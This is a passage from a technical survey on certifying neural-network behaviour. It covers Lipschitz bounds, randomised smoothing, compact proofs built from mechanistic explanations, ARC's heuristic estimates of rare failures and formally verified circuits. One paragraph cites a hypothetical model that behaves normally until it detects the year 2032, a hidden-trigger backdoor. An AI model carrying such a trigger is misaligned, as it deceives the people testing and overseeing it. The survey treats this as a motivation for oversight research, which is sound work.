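A network's Lipschitz constant provides a much cheaper certificate. A function *f* has Lipschitz constant *K* if moving the input by a distance δ never changes the output by more than *K*δ. For a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of *f*, the answer at *x* can't change within a radius of

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

If *f*(*x*) is 0.6 and *K* is 1, the radius is 0.6. Once *K* is known, each certificate takes only one run of the network.

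It is hard to find a small enough *K*. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid *K*, but the product can be enormous. For twelve layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is 4,096, and the radius in the example drops to 0.00015. The same exponential growth with depth makes the norm-based generalisation bounds so large.

Ordinary attention has an additional problem, which is that it has no Lipschitz constant at all. Consider a head whose tokens are single numbers, with each token serving as its own query, key and value. Let the three tokens be *R*, −*R* and *q*, and look at the output at the position of *q*:

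$$\frac{R\,e^{qR}-R\,e^{-qR}+q\,e^{q^2}}{e^{qR}+e^{-qR}+e^{q^2}}$$

At *q* = 0 the attention is equally divided and the output is 0. Increasing *q* slightly shifts attention from −*R* towards *R*, and the slope of the output at this point is (2*R*²+1)/3, which is 67 for *R* = 10 and 6,667 for *R* = 100. Because *R* can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds the slope for every input. Such a constant exists if the token vectors have bounded length, but it may be too large to give a useful radius.

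*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore drops attention. Its image classifier moves information between positions by shifting some features one place left, right, up or down, which preserves distances. The other layers either multiply by orthogonal matrices, which also preserve distances, or take absolute values, which never increase them. The network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however deep it is. Training moves the matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices, with small corrections for accumulated error.

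This design let Hu and colleagues train networks with 1 and 2 billion weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255, the larger network was right on 57.0% of images and certifiably right on 41.2%. That radius allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 steps, or 10,000 values by about a third of a step each. At a radius of 1, the certified share was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network.

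These certificates cover every input in a region around each image, for a network comparable in size to a small language model. But doubling the network from 1 to 2 billion weights added only about one percentage point at either radius. At the smaller radius, an earlier network with 86 million weights and additional synthetic training data had already reached 40.7%. The design has no attention, so the result doesn't transfer to transformers.

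### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, because it never looks inside. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the certified ℓ₂ radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

in the form given by Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, $p_B$ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

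With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.64. The formula works because moving the input by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. For any underlying classifier, the probability of the leading class can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹($p_A$) − δ/σ), and that of the runner-up can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹($p_B$) + δ/σ). These two bounds are equal at δ = *r*.

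The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. It holds only with a stated confidence because the probabilities are estimated from a sample. More sampling increases the radius very slowly. Even if 4,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the 95% lower limit on $p_A$ would be 0.99925, which gives a radius of about 1.6. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify.

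Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word, so versions for text change the tokens at random instead. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens. Its certificates cover every text within a certain edit distance of the input, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

Suppose a spam filter takes a majority vote over shortened versions of a message, each made by deleting every token with probability 0.9, and 99% of those versions are labelled spam. If someone replaces six tokens, the random deletions remove all six replacements with probability 0.9⁶, or 0.53. What remains is then exactly what the same deletions would leave of the original message. Only 1% of the original's shortened versions get a different label, so at least 52% of the edited message's shortened versions are still labelled spam, and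 the majority label doesn't change. With seven replacements the guaranteed share falls to 47%, which is less than a majority, so the certificate no longer holds.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and remain recognisable, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length, keeping roughly the same number of tokens from every long text. The proof must then account for how an edit that inserts or deletes a token changes the deletion rate. They tested the method with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on sentiment, spam and unreliable-news classification, using 4,000 samples to certify each text. The average certified edit distance was more than 50% larger than that of earlier methods, with accuracy at most 2% lower.

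They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 200-token text has about 10 million variants that differ by one substitution, so allowing only about five more edits can increase the count by that much.

Edit distance is also only a rough substitute for similarity of meaning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Inserting "not" is a single edit, but it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Deleting most of the digits from the addition checker's input would remove the information needed to judge the sum, so no amount of voting would help. Certified defences against adversarial prompts exist for chat models, but Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that these certify a wrapper around the model, not the model's own computation.

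### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same near the given input, not that it is right. If an attacker has already altered an image so that the classifier gets it wrong, the altered image may also have a certificate, which guarantees the same wrong answer for nearby images. Even a classifier that always gives the same answer has a perfect certificate for every input. The operator of a deployed system sees only the image that arrives, and can't tell from its certificate whether anyone has tampered with it.

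This is correct for a single input, but certificates are more informative about a whole population. On a labelled test set, researchers can measure the share of inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at radius ε, which means they stay correct after any change within ε. Suppose Hu and colleagues' 41.2% came from 50,000 images that had not influenced any choice about the model. Hoeffding's inequality would then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the model would correctly classify at least 40.6% of new images from the same distribution under any attack within that radius, although the operator wouldn't know which ones.

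Cullen and colleagues also object that attackers can choose how to change an input, and a certificate for one norm may offer little protection under another. On a 784-pixel image, an ℓ₂ radius of 1 covers changing every pixel by the same amount only if that amount is at most 1/28, or about 0.036. Rotating an image slightly can move it a long way in either norm while leaving it recognisable. The population guarantee doesn't help, since it assumes that attackers stay within the certified region. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, and recommend showing them only to trusted users.

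Cullen and colleagues accept in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they think words such as "guarantee" are likely to lead operators to neglect other precautions, creating what they call "security theater". Defenders of certification could also reply that the methods are still research tools for specialists, who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without that expertise will eventually rely on the same claims. Both answers depend on how people would react to certificates, which the paper does not measure. The mathematical objections are stronger because they hold even for an operator who understands exactly what the certificate means.

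## Can knowing a model's internal mechanism strengthen a proof about its behaviour?

Bound propagation uses a network's weights and does not require knowing how the network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its parts perform. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use these explanations to write compact proofs. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all of a model's inputs, and checking it takes much less computation than running the model on every input.

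### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer, one attention head, no feedforward part and about 8,300 weights. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run every model on all of them. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of inputs. This brute-force check is a proof, and no other proof can give a better bound. But it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

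All the models work in much the same way. The query and key matrices, or QK part, determine how much attention the last position gives to each number. The attention score hardly depends on the last number. It rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to, which multiplies the attention by 3.4. On the input 10, 7, 9, 3, about 76% of the attention goes to the 10, 22% to the 9 and 2% to the 7. The value and output matrices, or OV part, then copy, meaning that attending to a number raises its logit more than any other. Copying can fail for numbers below 7, but that matters only when all four input numbers are below 7, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

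The first shortcut needs only the fact that the model splits into these parts. Take one wrong answer. The model prefers the right answer to it if the difference between their logits is positive. Multiplying this difference by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, gives a sum with one term per position:

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}m_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention score for position *j*, and $m_j$ is what the difference would be if position *j* received all the attention. We ignore the small effects of order. If the model is right on both 10, 7, 7, 3 and 10, 9, 9, 3, the sum is positive for both. The sum for 10, 7, 9, 3 is the average of those two sums, so the model is right on that input too.

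The proof therefore only needs to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are at most 64³ (262,144) such combinations, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each.

Shorter proofs avoid going through all these combinations by relying on what the model has learned. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so one calculation can cover all of them by assuming the model copies the most harmful one. Because the attention score depends almost entirely on the number attended to, a list of 64 scores can replace most of a 64 × 64 table.

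| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Full account of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Full account, with shared numbers bounded separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last row shows the result of bounding two quantities separately when both depend on the same number. The proof then allows for combinations of values that can't occur, as the simplest form of bound propagation does. Gross and colleagues recover much of the lost tightness by moving the average effect of the shared number from one quantity to the other before bounding them.

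Checking combinations of three numbers takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, but it leaves some 790,000 inputs unconfirmed, though the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The next proof needs a sixteenth as many operations, but the accuracy it guarantees is another 25 percentage points lower. Testing 10,000 random inputs would support an accuracy of about 98.7% with 95% confidence, so sampling can give a tighter guarantee than a compact proof. The advantage of a compact proof is that its conclusion is certain and the calculation shows which inputs it covers.

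Better explanations of a model's mechanism seem to give stronger proofs about its behaviour. Some proofs replace the model's table of attention scores with a single list. Among such proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tends to be higher for models whose table the list approximates more closely. Even where this trend is clearest, it accounts for only 41% of the variation between models.

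### Small errors that add up

A mechanistic explanation never matches a trained model exactly, and a proof has to allow for the difference. Gross and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to compact proofs. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Replacing each matrix with its main pattern leaves a small error in each, and nobody can describe any structure in these errors. If we assume that they combine in the worst possible way, the upper bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial.

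For example, 1,000 errors of size 0.01 with random signs mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 10. To rule out the worst case, a proof needs either the full calculation, which it was meant to avoid, or a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason.

A proof can succeed or fail depending on how it bounds the error left by an approximation. The last number also affects the logits directly, through the residual stream. When the researchers approximated this effect by its main pattern and bounded the remaining error using only its singular values, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.0003%. A tighter bound on the same error raised it to 63.3%.

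### Group operations and modular addition

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. These networks have a single hidden layer and no attention. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 possible input pairs.

Each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection of four-dimensional space that permutes five evenly spaced vectors. According to the explanation, the networks store projections of such vectors. In an ideal network of this kind, the score for answering *z* to the inputs *x* and *y* depends only on the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which leaves every object in place exactly when *z* is correct. If the ideal network is right on one input, it is therefore right on all of them, so a single run is enough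 to check it. The verifier then bounds the difference between the trained network's scores and the ideal ones. Wherever the ideal network scores the correct answer above every other answer by more than this difference, the trained network is also right.

This takes 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but the average guarantee across all of them is only 50.4% because the bound is zero for about half. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 55 fit the explanation, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. The other 45 don't fit, for instance because some of the required neurons are missing. A proof based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of zero every time.

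Feedforward layers are harder to summarise because of their nonlinear functions. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The model's attention is fixed, so the feedforward layer does the nonlinear work. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

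$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\varphi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer and *k* is a multiple of 2π/59. The right side is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. Each neuron computes the ReLU for one value of φ, and its outgoing weights supply the other cosine. Adding up the neurons' contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one per neuron. The curve's slope is bounded, so each rectangle's error is small if the values of φ are close together.

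This gives a bound on the layer's error without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. For the four values of *k* that the main model uses, the error in the part of the ReLU that the proof covers is at most 48 to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the measured error is 3 to 5%. Yip and colleagues trained another 150 models. Where the numerical integration was accurate, the median bound was 40%, about half of what a naive argument gives. The explanation therefore tightens the bound, but 40% is still large, and Yip and colleagues do not turn these bounds into a guarantee that the model's answers are right.

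This transformer has about 200,000 weights, the most of any in the three studies. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 35,000 times as large. Of the transformers in these studies, only the much smaller ones of Gross and colleagues have a guaranteed accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

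### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) develops heuristic estimates, which avoid the problem of structureless errors by not assuming the worst case. They treat quantities as independent unless someone has found a reason why they are related. For the earlier sum, such an estimate would put the combined error at about 0.3 rather than 10.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, illustrates the idea with the question of what fraction of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers do, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. The heuristic estimate starts from one half and presumes that the checked numbers are unrelated to the others. The 20 cases above the expected 500 therefore raise it by only 20 in 1.07 billion, to about 50.000002%.

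ARC's rule is never to assume that a model's unexamined behaviour resembles its examined behaviour, because ARC is concerned about rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No test on present-day inputs would reveal this, but an analysis of the weights might.

The most developed result is for feedforward networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate such a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any of them. The simplest step uses the known result that a neuron whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average output after a ReLU of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

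Their method summarises each layer's activations with cumulants and uses them to estimate the next layer's. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method tracks cumulants up to some order *K* and mostly ignores the rest. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many nearly independent contributions, so the higher cumulants are small, and the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ for width *n*.

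Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that the method reaches the same accuracy as sampling about *n* times faster when the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. The proof requires polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With width 256, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight layers, it became worse than sampling once *K* reached 4.

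The method does especially well on rare events. In one test, the researchers used it to estimate how often a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. For events with a probability of around 2 in a million, the typical error was under 30%. Random sampling with 5,695 samples would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of including such an event, and would otherwise estimate the probability as zero.

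The method remains weak on deep networks, and ARC has organised a public contest to improve it. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase, which closed in October 2026, used random networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. The computing budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 random inputs, so a successful entry had to be more accurate than an estimate from a sample of that size.

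Replacing a proof with an estimate gives up any guarantee about the particular network. A compact proof holds for the given weights, and so does the result of a held-out test, at its stated confidence level. The theorem about cumulants bounds only the average error over random weights, and trained weights are far from random.

Suppose two neurons each have a normally distributed output with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a third applies a ReLU to their difference. The third neuron's average output is 0.56 if the first two are independent, but 0 if training has made them identical. An estimate that tracks covariances would get this right. But three signals can be related even when every pair is independent, for instance if the sign of one is always the product of the signs of the other two. For any fixed *K*, some relationships involve more than *K* signals at once.

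ARC hopes that whenever an estimate fails badly, some structure explains the failure and could be given to the estimator as advice. It hopes to detect this structure by monitoring training, since it may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. ARC concedes that such estimates can perform terribly, and that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure in this way. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, and found this slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable once training has changed the weights.

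### Counting a model's features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use a model's internal features to bound its loss on new text. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They insert it in the middle of GPT-2 small, so the later layers work from the rewritten activations, and treat the result as a stand-in for the original model. They then restrict the stand-in to a pool of features, and the bound grows with the number of pools they could have chosen.

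The dictionary has 24,576 features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal chose the pool using 200,000 tokens of text and measured the loss on 70,000 further sequences of 32 tokens each. The stand-in's measured loss is 7.37 bits per token, and the bound on the original model's loss is 14.84 bits, slightly below the 15.62 bits of random guessing. These figures use the same kind of smoothing as the compression bounds, but with α = 0.5, which can add up to 1 bit per token.

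Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a plain held-out bound would be tighter, and the difference is large. After smoothing, the loss lies in an interval 15.6 bits wide. With 70,000 sequences and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds

$$15.6\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 70{,}000}}\approx 0.07$$

bits to the measured loss. For a loss of 7.37 bits, the held-out bound is therefore 7.44. The original model's loss may differ slightly from the stand-in's, but the reported differences are small enough to keep its held-out bound below 8 bits.

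The justification for the looser bound is that it is meant to explain the model's generalisation by the small number of features the model uses. The breakdown below, from a nearly identical run, does not support that explanation. The totals include a further 0.1 bits for sampling error.

| Part of the bound, in bits | English text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in's measured loss | 7.35 | 16.19 |
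| Difference between the original and the stand-in | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Allowance for features outside the pool | 0.23 | 1.93 |
| Charge for choosing the pool | 6.96 | 6.95 |
| Total | 14.86 | 25.23 |

The term that depends on the feature count is almost the same for English as for random tokens. Nearly all the difference between the totals comes from the measured loss, which a held-out test would also give.

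The pool is also large, with 24,399 of the 24,576 features. The bound's term for the choice of pool is large mainly because it uses an estimate of the number of possible pools that is very inaccurate when the pool is nearly the whole dictionary. For a pool of *P* features out of *m*, the estimate of the logarithm of that number is *P* ln(*em*/*P*), which here is about 24,600, while the exact value is about 1,050. Using the exact value would reduce the term from 6.96 bits to 1.44 and the whole bound to about 9.3. If the pool contained every feature, there would be only one possible pool and the logarithm would be 0, but the formula would still give 24,576.

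Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also find that the bound for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, is 13.60 bits, which is smaller than the bound for GPT-2 small. They infer that larger models have more compressible representations. Part of the difference comes from Gemma's lower measured loss. The penalty for features is also smaller, at 6.49 bits, but the sizes of the two dictionaries and vocabularies fully explain this, and the designers of Gemma's autoencoder chose its dictionary size of 16,384 features.

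Another of their experiments suggests that the content of the features matters more than their number. They randomly reassigned which features were active, keeping the number of active features and their strengths the same. In GPT-2 small, the average difference in loss between the original model and the stand-in rose from about 0.2 bits to 6.5.

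## Can an interpretation of a model carry its own guarantee?

A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to guarantee the model's accuracy. Some researchers instead try to prove that the explanation is correct, for instance that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, or that an attention head does the same thing for every input in a range.

### How researchers find and test circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is indirect object identification. For example, a language model should predict "Anna" after "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to".

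Researchers test a proposed circuit by running the model on sample sentences and overwriting the activations of every component outside the circuit, a technique called patching. The new values may be zeros, averages over a dataset, or activations recorded on another sentence. If the output barely changes, the circuit passes. Automated searches often start with the whole network and delete one component at a time, as long as what remains still passes.

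The result depends on the replacement values, as it did for the five-digit adder of Quirke and colleagues. It also depends on the sample, because a deleted component may have no effect on any sampled input but determine the answer on another. The extra attention head in Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's proof behaves this way. The sample used to guide the search can't also serve as a held-out test.

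### Circuits that provably match the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a continuous region of inputs, made up of small balls around chosen examples. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output, and let $f_C(x\mid a)$ be the output of circuit *C* when the components outside it have the values *a*. The circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed choice of *a*,

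$$\|f_C(z\mid a)-f(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }z\text{ in the region}$$

It is patching-robust if, on each chosen example *x*,

$$\|f_C(x\mid a)-f(x)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }a\text{ that some input in the region produces}$$

Existing verifiers analyse one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit and the full network receive separate inputs, and the full network supplies the values of the components outside the circuit.

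Smaller circuits are easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses:

- In a quasi-minimal circuit, there is at least one component whose removal makes the circuit fail.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component makes it fail.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components makes it fail.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any circuit that passes.

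The basic algorithm goes through the components once and deletes each one if the verifier can prove that the rest still passes. Repeating this until no more deletions succeed gives a locally minimal circuit, though it might still be possible to remove two components together. If the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, that can't happen, and a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit.

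Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and activations from different inputs can always be combined into a state that some single input produces. Most networks probably violate the last condition. For example, if one neuron computes *x* and another computes −*x*, no input makes the first equal 1 and the second equal −2.

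Monotonicity also helps with finding the smallest circuit. For some sets of components, any circuit that leaves out the whole set fails, so a passing circuit must contain at least one member of every such set. No passing circuit can be smaller than the smallest collection that meets this condition. If that collection itself passes, it is a smallest circuit.

The experiments used image classifiers. The components were individual neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the rest. The table compares the input robustness of circuits found by sampling with that of circuits found using the verifier. The verified circuits all hold over the whole region by construction.

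| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

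Sampling took under a second. When the researchers varied the patched values instead of the inputs, 33 to 63% of the circuits found by patching in zeros or averages held throughout.

These failures may exaggerate how wrong the sampled circuits are. The search deletes components until the difference is just below δ, so a slight change of input can push the difference above δ even if the circuit works in much the same way. None of the networks was a transformer, and the method only works on networks the verifier can handle.

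### Claims about attention

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do work with transformers, but they certify narrower claims. Instead of a whole circuit, they consider where one attention head looks when every entry of every token's vector may change by up to ε. They ask three things:

- whether the same *k* tokens always receive the most attention;
- whether a chosen group of tokens always receives at least a given share of it;
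- how far the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, can vary.

The method first bounds each attention weight, then uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3, and the first is always the largest. The ranges alone would allow the first and second to tie at 0.5. To get tight ranges, the method describes the possible activations with polynomials, which represent the products of queries and keys more precisely than CROWN's linear bounds do.

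The table shows how often they could certify that the most-attended token stays the same. The last column is the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample, so no correct method could certify a larger share.

| Model | Layer | ε | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
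| GPT-2 small | second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million weights | second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

Only the first-layer result is fully proved. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers by a linear function, estimate the error from samples, and multiply the estimate by a safety factor such as 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample to their certificates in 450 checks, which is good evidence but not a proof. There is a provable limit on the error, but it is much looser.

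The radii are also very small, at 0.001 to 0.002. This is 3 to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the certificates do not cover any change of wording.

The certificates can still separate heads that share a label. Wang and colleagues had classified heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first layer of GPT-2 small, as heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word. On 60 sentences with a repeated name and ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified the most-attended token for head 0.10 every time and for head 0.1 only once. At ε = 0.002 they could certify neither. Without any perturbation, head 0.10 attended to the expected word in all 60 sentences and head 0.1 in only 36, so part of the difference was visible without certificates, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as invisible to inspection of single inputs.

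Stable attention doesn't mean that a head is important. In a toy model with two heads, the head with steadier attention was unnecessary because the task required attention to change with the input.

### Replacing a model block by block

If someone replaces each block of a transformer (one attention part and one feedforward part) with a slightly different version, how far can the final output move? Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves a limit. Suppose the replacement for block *i* is never off by more than $\varepsilon_i$, and block *j* and its replacement both have Lipschitz constant $L_j$. For *n* blocks, numbered from 0, the final error is at most

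$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\varepsilon_i\,L_{i+1}L_{i+2}\cdots L_{n-1}$$

because each block's error passes through all the later blocks. Andric wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The theorem is proved, but the values used in it for real models are mostly measurements. For TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights and 22 blocks, Andric set each $\varepsilon_i$ to the largest error on ten prompts totalling 251 tokens, although the theorem needs a limit that holds for every input. The Lipschitz constants are a mixture of bounds calculated from the weights and bounds that hold only within a small ball, and they range from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five blocks reported. If every block had a constant of 160,000, the theorem would allow an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow to more than 10¹⁰⁶, whereas the largest error Andric observed was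 about 2.

The replacements also use weights copied directly from the original model and run them in different software, so the only errors are numerical. The rebuilt TinyLlama matched the original's perplexity to within 0.00006. This confirms that the copying worked, but does not explain how the model computes its answers. Andric's certificates record the measurements and digital fingerprints of the files, so that anyone can repeat the check. The certificates would be more interesting if someone replaced a block with a simpler one that people could understand.

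In one experiment, shrinking the output of one block's feedforward part to a third of its size changed that block's output by up to 4.3 and the model's final hidden state by up to 42. The error thus grew about tenfold over six blocks, whereas the product of six constants of 160,000 would allow it to grow by a factor of 10³¹.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this question for networks with only feedforward layers. Deciding whether such a network contains a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a single given input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked in polynomial time, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve the problem for every network in polynomial time.

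If the circuit must match the network on all inputs, the problem is even harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching for an input on which it fails. The problem remains hard if the network is shallow or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues expect the results to matter for neuron-level searches in transformers too, because transformers contain feedforward layers.

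All of this concerns the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but consider it unlikely, because existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is weak, because poor search methods could produce the same results on networks whose circuits are easy to find.

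Quasi-minimal circuits avoid the problem. If we remove the components one at a time, in any order, some removal must turn a pass into a failure, because the whole network passes and the empty circuit fails. A binary search can find such a point in about log₂ *n* tests for *n* components, or about 20 tests for a million. The circuit just before that point contains one component known to matter, but many of the others may be superfluous.

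### Can any algorithm describe any network?

Even when we know which components matter, we may not know what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm. Suppose someone thinks the addition checker computes the carry from the last column as an intermediate step. They need a map that picks out the part of the model's activations that stores this carry. They then run the model on one sum, but replace that part of the activations with the same part from a run on another sum. The algorithm passes if, after many such swaps, the model gives the answers the algorithm would give with the swapped carry.

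*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Méloux and colleagues from the same year that many algorithms can align with one network. This matters only if an explanation is supposed to be unique. Someone who just wants to predict the model's answers in the tested situations can use any of them. But two such algorithms may predict different answers in other situations, or suggest different ways to edit the model.

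Sutter and colleagues prove the stronger result that, if the map may be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The main assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. The activations then identify the input, so the map can itself compute the algorithm's intermediate value and, after a swap, output activations that lead to the required answer. The proof also assumes that such activations exist in every layer, that the possible inputs can be listed (as texts can), and that the network has enough neurons to represent the algorithm's variables.

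The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights and an algorithm for indirect object identification. Flexible maps gave perfect agreement between model and algorithm even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, agreement rose during training, roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

The theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that restriction, and there is evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly. Testing the map on new material is a more convincing safeguard. When the test sentences contained names that the flexible map had not seen in training, agreement was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised the names in its training data. Such a test covers only a sample of inputs, so it does not guarantee that the interpretation holds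 for all of them.

### What attributions leave out

Feature attributions explain an output in terms of the input rather than the model's components. They assign each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete, meaning that these numbers add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on some baseline inputs. Both are also linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's number depends only on its own function.

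*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties can make attributions useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes. For example, the single-feature models $x^2-x$ and $x-x^2$ both output 0 at $x=1$ and at the baseline $x=0$, so completeness forces both attributions at $x=1$ to be 0. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

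The theorem applies to any rule that uses a feature's attribution to decide between two such behaviours. The rule's worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

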